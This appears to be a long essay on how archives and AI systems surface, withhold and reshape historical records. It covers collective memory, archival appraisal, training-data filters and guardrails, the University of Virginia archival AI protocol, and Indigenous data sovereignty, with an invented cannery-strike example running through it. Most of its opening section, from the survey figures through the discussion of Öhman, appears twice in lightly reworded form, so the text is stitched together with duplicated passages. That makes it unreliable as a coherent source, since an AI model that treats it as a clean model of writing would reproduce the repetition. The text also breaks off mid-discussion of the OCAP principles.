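# AI Systems as Gatekeepers of Cultural and Historical Memory: Who Should Decide What They Show, Withhold and Change

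## How archives and AI systems decide what people see of the past

People learn about the past from relatives, teachers, monuments and books, whose writers learn much of it from archives. An archive keeps records, which are documents, images, recordings and data files that serve as evidence of something that happened. In the last few years, people have also begun to ask AI systems such as ChatGPT about the past. These systems select and condense what archives, libraries and communities hold, and sometimes withhold it. Several groups claim the authority to govern that selection, and their claims conflict.

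There are few good figures on how many people ask chatbots about history. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans, in which 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans said they had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. The share who have asked a chatbot about any part of history must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher. The figures don't measure how often people asked or how far they believed the answers.

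### What a group remembers and what it stores

Collective memory is what the members of a group share and pass on about their past. *Cultural Memory Studies* (Erll and Nünning, 2008) traces its study to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who argued in the 1920s that even private recollection depends on the social groups people belong to. The historian Marc Bloch objected that Halbwachs had simply applied ideas from individual psychology to groups. The objection has merit because groups cannot literally remember, and Astrid Erll grants in the handbook's introduction that "memory" is a metaphor at this level. Groups instead use monuments, museums, anniversaries and archives to remind people of events they never experienced.

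Collective memory is also different from history. It rests on historical facts, but the legal scholar Shur-Ofry (2025) points out in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* that the same event can mean entirely different things to different communities, which can happen even when they all have their facts right.

Aleida Assmann, a German scholar of literature and culture, wrote the handbook's chapter on what a culture keeps in use and what it only stores. She calls what stays in use the canon, the small stock of texts, people, places and dates that a society continues to teach, stage and celebrate. She calls what is stored the archive. She compares the two to a museum that shows a few prestigious objects in its exhibition rooms and keeps the rest in the cellar or attic. Stored objects are safe but unused until somebody retrieves them and works out what they mean. Works can move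 from the archive to the canon, and former classics can move to the archive. Some things are in neither because people burned, censored or lost them.

### What an archive does to a record

In an invented example, an oral historian in 2019 records a 74-minute interview with a retired cannery worker about a 1962 strike at her plant. The worker names the foreman who beat a picketer and repeats the slur he shouted. She also admits that her brother crossed the picket line.

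An archive or AI system can surface, withhold or reshape this recording. To *surface* a record means to show someone the record or its contents. To *withhold* it means to keep back something the archive or system has or could get, either by refusing openly or by leaving it out without saying so. To *reshape* it means to pass it on in changed form, whether shortened, translated, paraphrased or merged with other material.

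The worker is the first to decide what people can hear of her recording. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the narrator, the person who tells the story, holds the copyright in the original recording. She may delete, restrict or redact parts of it, close it until a set date, or refuse to release it at all. The worker closes the nine minutes about her brother until 2045.

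The next step is appraisal, the choice of what to keep. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary quotes a list of five things for an archivist to weigh: who made the record and why, how good its information is, what related records exist, who might use it and under what limits, and whether the benefit of keeping it justifies the cost. The US National Archives keeps only 1–3% of federal records permanently, and the agency that created a record makes the first proposal about how long to keep it. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought archivists should not destroy records. Hardly anyone who appraises records professionally now agrees, but it is hard to deny that people who choose what to save help determine what the archive is.

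One common criterion for selecting records is the importance of whoever created them. An archivist who uses it will take the company's board minutes and may pass over the cannery worker's interview. The dictionary quotes a complaint that this method excludes "powerless transactions". Suppose, though, that the county archive accepts the recording.

Arrangement places the interview among the archive's other records. Archivists try to keep any order the creator left and to respect provenance, which is a record's documented origin and the chain of people and organisations that have held it. The Society of American Archivists explains that they do this to protect context. The interview therefore stays with the same historian's forty others, where a reader can see that he also interviewed the foreman, rather than going into a file on labour disputes, where a researcher interested in strikes would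 look first.

Archivists then write the catalogue entries and finding aids (guides to a collection) that the Society of American Archivists treats as the means of discovery. An archivist with a backlog might describe a recording about a strike only as "Recollections of cannery employment, 1955–1970". Nobody who searches for "strike" would find it. This is an archival silence, a gap in the record left by what people did not write down, keep, catalogue or consult.

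Access rules come last. Limits on access may come from the donor, the law, the archive or another agency, according to the Society of American Archivists' *conditions governing access*, an entry on the catalogue field in which archivists tell readers about such limits. The society's *access restriction* entry quotes archivists who argue that without reasonable restrictions, many people would destroy their records rather than hand them over. Without one, the cannery worker might never have mentioned her brother. Another archivist in the same entry holds that the public has a right to know that a record is restricted and how to gain access to it. Professional codes of ethics guide archivists in using these powers, which are considerable.

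Even a reader who finds the open part may get less than the worker gave. Most readers will use the transcript, because they can search and cite it. The University of New Mexico's *What the archive can't hold* recommends keeping the recording beside it, because the pauses are part of the meaning and are lost in prose.

### Where silences enter

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gave the standard account of how such gaps build up. He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people create sources, assemble archives, construct narratives from those archives, and decide in retrospect what was significant. The town newspaper of 1962 may have printed only the company's statement. The archive may have turned the interview down. A county historian may never have consulted the interview, or may have consulted it and given the strike only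 a footnote.

Trouillot meant these moments as tools for thinking, and in practice they overlap. They are useful because silences with different origins need different remedies. In one chapter he tells the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, using evidence that other historians already had and only needed repositioning. The wider neglect of the revolution was harder to correct because contemporaries had found a successful slave revolt unthinkable and had already presented it as insignificant in the sources they left. A better search tool can help with the first kind of silence but can do very little about the second, and no AI system will recover an interview that nobody recorded.

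### The same recording in an AI system

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from text that its developers choose. The worker's interview can be included in that text only if it exists in digital form, and Shur-Ofry notes that copyright, which lasts for generations, can stop archives from digitising what they hold. Suppose the county archive has put the transcript online without the nine minutes.

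AI developers filter web text before training models on it. Some filters judge quality by how closely a text resembles Wikipedia and similar pages. Research reviewed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) found that these filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, so they may give a low score to a transcript of an old woman's spoken English.

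Word lists are cruder. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed the reverse, at much lower rates. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They were linguistics students, and the sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so that percentage shouldn't be applied to the web at large.

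A filter that uses a word list could drop the cannery worker's page because it contains a slur. She repeats the slur as testimony, but the filter can't distinguish testimony from abuse. If it drops the page, the developer has withheld it from the model, quite possibly without anyone at the company having read any of it. Readers can learn about the nine closed minutes from the archive's catalogue, but no catalogue lists the filtered page.

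If the transcript does get through, training files no copy of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and each document shifts them slightly. How well a fact survives this depends heavily on how big the model is and how often the subject comes up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications behind them and some with fewer than fifty, and checked about 8,900 of the answers for accuracy. For 16 models of comparable design they fitted the formula

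$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the training text contains about it. The Greek letters inside the brackets are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Because of the logarithms, recall depends on proportional increases in coverage, so going from ten works to a hundred helps about as much as going from a hundred thousand to a million, at least on the steep part of the curve. Size and coverage together explain 60% of the variation. The test covered references rather than events, but a strike with only three web pages about it would still be near the bottom of the curve.

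Models tend to mix up rare facts with popular ones, as *RPDR* (2026) notes, so a question about a little-known cannery strike may return details of a more famous one. This changes what people see of the past, though nobody chose the change. By contrast, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised certain books so thoroughly that the researchers could reconstruct one from a single opening prompt. Books by Lewis Carroll, Joyce, Tolkien and Rowling were among those that yielded large amounts of text. Models thus retain what Assmann calls the canon much more reliably than what she calls the archive.

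In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, the political scientist Öhman (2025) goes further. He argues that training data are material traces of the past, so everything a model does with them is an act of memory, and that the power to worry about is the past's power over the present. He is right about where the data come from, but he seems to me to underrate the filters, which living people choose.

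## How archives and AI systems decide what people see of the past

People learn about the past from relatives, teachers, monuments and books, and the writers of those books learn much of it from archives. Archives keep records, which are documents, images, recordings and data files that serve as evidence of past events. In the last few years, people have also begun asking AI systems such as ChatGPT about the past. These systems select and condense material held by archives, libraries and communities, and sometimes withhold it. Several groups claim the authority to govern that selection, and their claims conflict.

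There are few good figures on how many people ask chatbots about history. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 18.6% of 1,000 Americans and 12.7% of 1,000 Germans said they had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. The share who have asked a chatbot about any part of history must be at least as high, and is probably much higher. These figures don't measure how often people asked or how far they believed the answers.

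### What a group remembers and what it stores

Collective memory is what the members of a group share and pass on about their past. *Cultural Memory Studies* (Erll and Nünning, 2008) traces the study of it to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who argued in the 1920s that even private recollection depends on the people someone associates with. The historian Marc Bloch objected at the time that Halbwachs had simply applied ideas from individual psychology to groups. Bloch had a point, because a nation has no brain to remember with, and Astrid Erll grants in the book's introduction that "memory" is a metaphor when applied to groups. Groups instead use monuments, museums, anniversaries and archives to remind people of things they never lived through.

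Collective memory is also different from history. It rests on historical facts, but the legal scholar Shur-Ofry (2025) points out in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* that the same event can mean different things to different communities. This can happen even when each community has its facts right.

Aleida Assmann, a German scholar of literature and culture, wrote the handbook's chapter on what a culture keeps in use and what it merely stores. She calls the first the canon, the small stock of texts, people, places and dates that a society continues to teach, stage and celebrate. She calls the second the archive. She compares the two to a museum that displays a few prestigious objects in its exhibition rooms and keeps the rest in the cellar or attic. The stored objects are safe but go unused until somebody retrieves and interprets them. Works can move in either direction,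 and former classics can end up in the archive. Some things never reach the archive because people burned, censored or lost them.

### What an archive does to a record

In an invented example, an oral historian in 2019 interviews a retired cannery worker about a 1962 strike at her plant. In the 74-minute recording, she names the foreman who beat a picketer, repeats the slur he shouted, and admits that her own brother crossed the picket line.

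An archive or AI system can surface, withhold or reshape this recording. To *surface* a record is to show someone the record or its contents. To *withhold* it is to keep back something one has or could get, either by openly refusing or by silently leaving it out. To *reshape* it is to pass it on in changed form, such as a summary, a translation or a blend with other material.

The worker is the first to decide what others may hear. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the narrator (the person who tells the story) holds the copyright in the original recording. The narrator may delete, restrict or redact parts of it, close it until a set date, or refuse to release it. The worker closes the nine minutes about her brother until 2045.

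Appraisal, the choice of what to keep, comes next. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary quotes a list of five things for an archivist to weigh: who made the record and why, how good its information is, what related records exist, who might use it and under what limits, and whether the benefit of keeping it justifies the cost. The US National Archives keeps only 1–3% of federal records permanently, and the agency that created a record makes the first proposal about how long to keep it. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought destroying records should not be an archivist's job. Hardly any archivists who do appraisal now agree, but it is hard to deny that people who choose what to save help shape the archive.

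Archivists commonly rank records by the importance of whoever created them. An archivist who does this will take the company's board minutes and may pass over the cannery worker's interview. The dictionary quotes a complaint that this method excludes "powerless transactions". The county archive might still accept the recording.

Arrangement determines where the interview sits among the other records. Archivists try to respect provenance, meaning a record's documented origin and who has held it since, and to keep whatever order its creator left. The Society of American Archivists explains that this protects context. The interview therefore stays with the same historian's forty others, where a reader can see that he also interviewed the foreman, rather than going into a file on labour disputes, where a researcher interested in strikes would look first.

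Archivists then describe the material in catalogue entries and finding aids (guides to a collection), which, as the Society of American Archivists notes, people use to discover what an archive holds. An archivist with a backlog describes the recording as "Recollections of cannery employment, 1955–1970". Because the description omits the word "strike", nobody who searches for that word will find the recording. This is an archival silence, a gap that arises when people do not record, keep, catalogue or consult something.

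Access rules come last. The donor, the law, the archive or another agency may limit access, according to the Society of American Archivists' entry on *conditions governing access*, the catalogue field where archivists tell readers about such limits. The Society's *access restriction* entry quotes archivists who think reasonable restrictions help research, because without them many people would destroy their records rather than hand them over. Without one, the cannery worker might never have mentioned her brother. Another archivist in the same entry holds that the public has a right to know that a restriction exists and how to gain access. Professional codes of ethics guide archivists in using these considerable powers.

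Even a reader who finds the open part may miss some of what the worker conveyed, because many readers will use the transcript, which they can search and cite. The University of New Mexico's *What the archive can't hold* recommends keeping the recording with the transcript, since pauses are part of the meaning and are lost in prose.

### Where silences enter

In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Trouillot (1995) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they make archives, when they make narratives from the archives, and when they later decide what was significant. The town newspaper of 1962 may have printed only the company's statement about the strike. The archive may have turned down the interview. A county historian may never have consulted the interview, or may have read it and given the strike only a footnote.

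Trouillot meant these moments as tools for thinking, and in practice they overlap. They are useful because silences with different origins need different remedies. In one chapter he tells the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, using evidence already available in the sources; he only had to reposition it. The wider neglect of the revolution was harder to correct. He argues that contemporaries found the revolution unthinkable even as it happened, so they already treated it as insignificant in the sources they left. A better search tool can help with a case like the colonel's, but it can do much less about sources that were skewed from the start, and no AI system can recover an interview that nobody recorded.

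### The same recording in an AI system

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from text that its developers choose. The worker's interview can be part of that text only in digital form, and Shur-Ofry notes that copyright, which lasts for generations, can stop archives from digitising what they hold. Suppose the county archive has put the transcript online without the nine minutes.

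Developers filter the text they collect from the web before training AI systems on it. Some filters judge quality by how closely text resembles Wikipedia and similar pages. These filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to research reviewed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). They may give a low score to a transcript of an old woman's spoken English.

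Word lists are cruder. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a larger share of the sentences about cisgender people, though its rates were much lower. Two annotators, both linguistics students, then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so that percentage can't be applied to the web at large.

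A filter based on a word list could drop the page where the cannery worker repeats the slur, because it cannot distinguish testimony from abuse. The developer would then have withheld her page from the model, quite possibly without anyone at the company having read a line of it. Readers can learn about the nine closed minutes from the archive's catalogue, but no catalogue lists the filtered page.

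If the transcript does get through, training files no copy of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and each document shifts them slightly. How well a fact survives this depends heavily on how big the model is and how often the subject comes up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications behind them and some with fewer than fifty, and checked the roughly 8,900 references that came back. For 16 models of comparable design they fitted the formula

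$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much the training text contains about it. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from ten works to a hundred improves recall about as much as going from a hundred thousand to a million, on the steep part of the curve. Size and coverage together explain 60% of the variation. The test covered references rather than events, but a strike with only three web pages about it would still be near the bottom of the curve.

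Models tend to mix up rare facts with popular ones, as *RPDR* (2026) notes, so a question about the cannery may bring back details of a more famous strike. This is reshaping, though nobody chose it. At the other extreme, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised certain books so thoroughly that they could reconstruct one from a single passage. The models yielded large amounts of text from books by Carroll, Joyce, Tolkien and Rowling, among others. In Assmann's terms, the weights hold the canon much better than the archive.

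Öhman (2025) argues in *Wherever there is AI there is memory* that training data are material traces of the past, so everything a model does with them is an act of memory. He thinks the power we should worry about is the power of the past over the present. He is right about where the material comes from, but he underrates the importance of the filters, which living people choose.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers, including when it refuses. Developers may train a model to avoid accusing named private individuals of crimes, in which case it leaves the foreman out of the story. Many also add guardrails, separate models that screen questions and answers, and these differ by maker. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of the flags from Meta's Llama-Guard, whose categories derive from the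 company's usage policy, were for intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 22.8% of its flags were for politically sensitive topics. Llama-Guard could plausibly block the interview because of the foreman's name, and Qwen3Guard because of the strike.

The recording has its best chance of reaching people through retrieval, where the system looks up documents when someone asks a question and answers from them. The system can then cite the transcript, and the archive can later take the transcript down. The cannery no longer has to be famous, but it must come up in the search, and Makhortykh warns that search algorithms do not necessarily put heritage institutions first. An archive can also run retrieval itself. Douglas Boyd, who directs an oral history centre at the University of Kentucky, designed his SpeakEZ system to be closed so that no interview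 is used for machine learning, according to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026). In its notice *University of North Texas College of Information*, IMLS, the US federal agency for museums and libraries, describes a Texas project that aims to build search, question answering and summaries for oral history collections.

The operator is the business or institution that builds a product on a developer's model and gives the model standing instructions. A museum might tell the model to quote only from its own collection. A company that sells homework help might tell it to keep violence out of answers to children.

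Finally, a user asks what happened at the cannery in 1962. The system may quote the worker and link to the transcript, refuse to answer, or report that "employees recalled tensions with management", which is true but omits the beating. The user can ask for more, but will only know to do so if the answer suggests that something is missing. Shur-Ofry worries that such summaries distance people from the source materials, especially for extreme events that readers struggle to grasp as real. A link is of limited help because users who already have an answer have little reason to open it.

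Five groups claim authority over these choices. Archivists and librarians claim it as trustees because they keep the records and know where each one came from. Communities of origin (the people who made a record or are described in it, and their descendants) claim it because the record is about their own lives. Advocates of open access would give nobody a veto because the public needs the whole record to check a story about the past. States claim it through law because they can bind everyone else and, in democracies, answer to voters. Developers and their users claim it because developers build the systems, and users ask the questions and can judge for themselves what they want to know.

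## The case for archivists and libraries as trustees of the record

A trustee looks after something for other people and answers to them for it. Archivists and librarians see themselves in roughly this position. When a company asks for a copy of their records, someone has to consider both the donors, who set conditions on their gifts, and future users, many of whom are not yet born. On this view, the people who answer for the record should also decide whether an AI system may be trained on it, although the most influential English archivist of the last century wanted archivists to decide very little.

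### From keeping records to choosing them

Hilary Jenkinson, whose manual appeared in 1922, wanted archivists to leave as little mark on the record as possible. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, traces this to Jenkinson's view of how records come about. A cannery clerk writes up the payroll to pay wages, not to persuade historians, so they can trust it more than the owner's memoirs. Hohmann (2016) explains that people doing routine work have no agenda beyond finishing the transaction, so no other agenda shapes the records they produce. An archivist who later picks out the "important" papers introduces one. Jenkinson therefore held that only the office that made the records could legitimately destroy them.

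The argument is stronger than its reputation suggests, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to. A company's payroll is good evidence of wages but no evidence of a beating on the picket line, because the company had no business reason to record the beating. An interview with a retired worker would not even count as an archive under Jenkinson's definition, since a historian made it for later readers.

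Between 1930 and 1952 the US federal government created seven times as many records as in its whole earlier history. Nobody could afford to store them all, and scholars could not have searched them. So Theodore Schellenberg, at the US National Archives, defined archives as the records that somebody has judged worth keeping permanently for research. He wanted archivists to look for evidence of how an agency worked, and for information about the people, places and events it dealt with. He trusted them to judge this because most had trained as historians. Jenkinson thought historians would favour whatever suited their own research, and that nobody could predict what later ones would want. He was right about prediction, but his alternative was worse because it left the choice to the officials whose conduct the records document.

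Schwartz and Cook (2002) argued in *Archives, Records, and Power* that the neutral archivist is a professional myth, because appraisal, description and access rules all shape what a society can know about its past. They did not allege a conspiracy, and they granted that readers can find dissenting voices in official files. They wanted archivists to admit their power so that other people could question it and hold them to account.

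If Schwartz and Cook are right, archivists have to base their claim to authority over AI on the fact that they work under rules outsiders can check, not on impartiality.

Some archivists have given up possession of the records as well. In post-custodial practice, the creators of records keep them, and the archive helps with storage, description and access. The cannery workers' union might keep its minute books in its own hall while the county archive scans them, catalogues the scans and takes them down if the union asks. The archive's authority comes from its agreement with the union. Terry Cook took up the idea in a 1994 essay on electronic records. Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, quote his warning that archivists who only handed out facts would "be replaced by software packages".

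### What the professional codes require

The Society of American Archivists asks its members to provide the widest possible access, within limits set by law, privacy, donor contracts and "cultural protections". They should work with donors and communities to make sure any restriction is appropriate, documented and fairly enforced. If a community has designated material as culturally sensitive, archivists should not copy or distribute it without that community's express permission.

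The International Council on Archives' code of ethics, adopted in 1996, calls for the widest possible access and impartial service to all users. Under the code, archivists should keep their agreements with donors, but try to renegotiate them in favour of openness as circumstances change. When handling sensitive material, they should respect the privacy of the people in the records, especially those who had no say in what happened to the records.

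Nobody wrote these codes with AI in mind, and people now quote the American one to support opposing positions. Leo Lo, the university librarian at Virginia, reads it as a basis for putting conditions on AI training. *Library and Archives 101*, from Authors Alliance, a US group that favours wide access to knowledge, reads it as supporting broad access without discrimination and offering very little support for judging users by what they plan to do.

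### Training as a permanent step

Lo (2026) argues in *Memory Without Origin* that archivists have been applying the wrong doctrine to AI companies. Access doctrine lets a user consult a record unless someone can point to a specific harm. Stewardship doctrine applies when an institution is considering a permanent and consequential step with its collection, and it requires a positive reason to go ahead.

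Letting a student read the cannery transcript is a matter of access, but Lo argues that giving it to a company to train a general-purpose model is a matter of stewardship, because no later archivist can reverse the decision. (How far engineers can undo training is a separate technical question.) The archive also can't inspect or correct the model's later answers. A user may learn from a chatbot that a community lost its land in 1887 but have no way to find out which archive holds the proof, a problem Lo calls memory without origin.

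Archivists already accept part of this. They expect to have to justify destroying records, which nobody can reverse. But publishing a record is irreversible too. An archive that puts a transcript online cannot recall the copies or make a historian forget what she read. Authors Alliance makes the similar point that scholars regularly absorb facts they could never trace to a source. Lo can answer that historians usually cite their sources and that a model may shape millions of conversations, but those are differences of degree. His distinction works well for unpublished letters but much less well for a transcript that has been on the web for years.

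### The Virginia protocol

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) turns the argument into rules. An archive may allow retrieval systems that search and cite its collections, research that it oversees, and narrow models that it can shut down and that are trained only or mainly on its own holdings. The presumption is against training or adapting general-purpose models, and exceptions need a written justification. The rules do not cover ordinary circulating books or public domain material that is free of donor, community and ethical restrictions.

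The Protocol has three pillars, and the first is provenance and attribution. Lo uses "provenance" more narrowly than archivists usually do, to mean the ability to trace an AI system's output to the items it used as evidence. An assistant that quotes the cannery worker would have to name the collection, item, archive and, where available, the minute of the recording, and provide a link. If it can't, it must report that it lacks the evidence, or give only what it can cite and tell the user that it has left something out.

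The second pillar covers duties to donors and communities. Archives must honour deeds of gift, cultural protocols and expectations of privacy, and decline uses when unclear obligations make them too risky. Lo supplies model clauses for new gifts. The standard clause lets the archive use the material in its own AI tools but requires a new written agreement for any broader training. A stricter one prohibits general-purpose training.

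The third pillar, institutional control, includes a "Right to Stop", which lets the archive order a company to stop taking in its material and demand that it retire or destroy the model. Lo concedes that companies are unlikely to destroy a large commercial model built from many sources. In that case the archive can only end new uses and have its material removed from retrieval. The right is therefore weakest for the models that worry him most, which helps explain why he would rather keep archival material out of them from the start. A later abstract from the University of Virginia (2026) replaces "control" with "accountability" but keeps the presumption against broad commercial training.

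Authors Alliance welcomes the citation rules for retrieval but objects to applying them to training. It argues that current methods can only estimate how much a document influenced an answer, so no company could meet the requirement and it would amount to a ban. Lo largely accepts the premise but replies that irreversible steps should be held to a higher standard than today's technology can meet, and that archives should decline if companies fall short. It would be more candid to call his position a ban with exceptions.

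Retrieval can also do harm, even with perfect citations. *Provenance Without Context*, by the archivist who writes as metaarchivist, describes what happened when the newspaper *Die Zeit* applied an AI-powered search tool to newly opened German records. People searched for the names of neighbours, clergy, police officials and their own grandparents. Such readers can learn from a citation where a name appears, but they may still not know what its appearance means.

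### Scanning in exchange for training rights

Most archives have far more paper than they can afford to scan, and AI companies have started offering to pay. Lo wants archives to make separate agreements for scanning and for the right to train AI on the scans. Otherwise, a library desperate to clear a backlog may sell permanent training rights for a single payment without knowing what they will be worth.

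He thinks a more ordinary contract is easier to miss. It may let a scanning firm keep copies of everything it scans and use them without limit. The archive has then given away the training rights by the time it ships the boxes, possibly without anyone mentioning AI. Still, these trades can be worth making. Authors Alliance points to Google Books, for which libraries gave access to their shelves and received scans they could never have afforded.

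### Who holds the trustees to account

Archivists are not elected, a problem that already worried the German archivist Hans Booms in the early 1970s. He argued that records have only the value society gives them, and that society should therefore appraise them. According to Tschan, he first planned to study public opinion to find out what society valued, but dropped the idea as unworkable. He settled on studying the institutions that society relies on to carry out its wishes, which again left archivists to judge what was valuable.

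Trustees are seldom elected, and people put up with their power because somebody can hold them to the terms of the trust. A donor can do that with a signed deed, which the picketer whom the foreman beat does not have. Lo suggests that a committee review AI requests, and he mentions archivists as members. He reserves no seats for donors or communities, which is a real gap but an easy one to fill.

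The charge that archives created many of the silences themselves is harder to answer. Jaillant and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 97.7% of UK archive workers identified as white, compared with 87.5% of the whole workforce. They also asked whether AI eases or worsens the lack of racial and ethnic diversity in collections, and in May and June 2024 they interviewed 20 archivists, curators, academics and other experts, mostly from large institutions in Europe and the United States.

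Cataloguing is slow and expensive. AI can cheaply add descriptions to neglected collections, so that people can find colonial photographs without searching for the racist terms in the original captions. Jeff Steward of Harvard Art Museums thought AI could go through the entire collection in a couple of days and pick out the parts that curators most need to review.

Javier de la Rosa of the National Library of Norway reported that when the library scanned books in the languages of the Indigenous Sami, its text-recognition software produced unusable text. The library also trained models on a century of newspapers, and the models picked up the hatred of certain communities expressed in them. At Stanford, Nicole Coleman reported that when a colleague used Google's Gemini to transcribe a nineteenth-century diplomat's letters, it stopped at passages about slavery that its safety settings treated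 as harmful. Newer models may do better, but word-list filters fail in the same way.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and people from libraries and archives predictably want a larger say in how companies design AI. But their examples suggest that AI mostly helped where good records were poorly catalogued and mostly did harm where the records themselves were skewed.

The Sami case also complicates Lo's presumption. Sami speakers gave the Norwegian library annotated recordings because they wanted its speech-recognition models to work for them. Under the Virginia rules, releasing such a model to the public would count as external use and need separate review. If refusal is the default, communities that want these systems to include them may have to wait for permission from the institutions that overlooked them before.

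### What archives can still bargain over

A county archive has little chance of dictating terms to Google, so Lo proposes that archives act together. Twelve American university libraries founded the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), a voluntary commitment that runs for a year from April 3, 2026. Signatories apply a presumption against broad commercial training, but each can still approve any request. They also share a confidential ledger of what companies have asked for and on what general terms.

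The ledger leaves out prices, presumably because of competition law. A small archive that joins can therefore learn what kind of deal others were offered, but not what it was worth. The commitments also do not apply to earlier scanning partnerships, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*.

The conditions libraries set on access do not bind anyone who copies their material without asking. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), a notice from Europe's national librarians, says that many libraries have seen the effects of bots copying content from their websites. Authors Alliance reports that the University of North Carolina's library tried a series of defences and that the crawlers adapted to each one, in part by routing their traffic through home internet connections.

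Archives have more leverage with material they have never put online. Lo told The Tulane Hullabaloo (*Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material*) that companies are asking for unpublished letters, oral histories and manuscript drafts, many of which exist in only one place, so a company has to go to the archive for them. But Authors Alliance warns that an archive that can sell exclusive material has a reason to keep it offline for everybody. An archive could avoid this by publishing its scans for readers whatever it decides about AI training, but crawlers could then copy them too.

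## The case for the communities the records come from

The unpublished material that gives archives their bargaining power includes recordings, photographs and field notes of people who had little say in how these records were made or kept. For almost thirty years, Indigenous peoples have been developing what they call data sovereignty, the claim that such records are theirs to govern, whichever archive holds them.

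In an invented example, an anthropologist in 1931 pays a man two dollars to record a mourning song that, by custom, only his clan may hear. The singer dies in 1940, and the anthropologist leaves the disc to a university archive. In 2026 an AI company asks for the archive's sound recordings. The archive has a deed signed by the anthropologist but nothing from the clan. Advocates of data sovereignty think the singer's people should decide how to answer the company's request.

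### Why one person's consent may not settle it

*Enhancing Stewardship of Indigenous Peoples' Data, Information, and Knowledges in Libraries* describes how researchers, especially anthropologists, documented Indigenous knowledge without consent and left the results in libraries, archives and museums. The singer did consent, but only to singing for one visitor with a disc-cutting machine. But hardly anyone who appears in an archive agreed to AI training, so if missing consent were the whole argument, the foreman in the cannery worker's interview would have as good a claim as the clan.

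The clan can also point to harm that falls on a group. The Havasupai, a small tribe in Arizona, gave blood in the 1990s for research on diabetes, and university scientists later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of where it came from. That hurt people who had never given blood, and privacy law does little for them because it protects identifiable individuals. The example is awkward, though, because the finding may well be true, and a right to decide how outsiders use your blood is easier to defend than a right to stop them from contradicting your history.

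Kerri Malloy, who teaches Native American studies at San José State University, argues in Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations' Data Needs* that tribal nations are governments, and nobody expects a state government to give outsiders unrestricted authority over its records. An archive's permission to use a file therefore doesn't replace the tribe's. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) supports this view by recognising a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge as well as rights to land.

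The comparison with governments suits some records better than others. Governments control their own files, but they can't stop foreigners from writing about them. The song resembles a government's own file, while the anthropologist's diary of his summer with the clan is more like a foreigner's book. Advocates often claim control over both kinds of record. *AI Reflections*, from the University of British Columbia's teaching centre, counts anything about Indigenous peoples, or from them or their territories, as Indigenous data. That covers the diary, every newspaper report on a tribal election, and the laser scans that entrants to the 2025 OpenAI to Z Challenge searched for lost Amazonian settlements. The argument from self-government doesn't justify control over all of these records without the argument about harm.

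### The principles

The oldest of the written standards came out of a Canadian survey of First Nations and Inuit health. In 1998 the committee in charge of the survey settled on the principles of ownership, control and access, and it soon added possession, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of a research project. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves, whoever holds it, and can decide who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre describes as the way to assert and protect ownership.

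Possession matters most for AI, because a nation whose disc is at the university can't refuse the company on its own and has to persuade the university to do so. The Centre registered OCAP as a trademark after finding that researchers were misrepresenting it. It also insists that the principles are specifically for First Nations and that each nation may interpret them in its own way.

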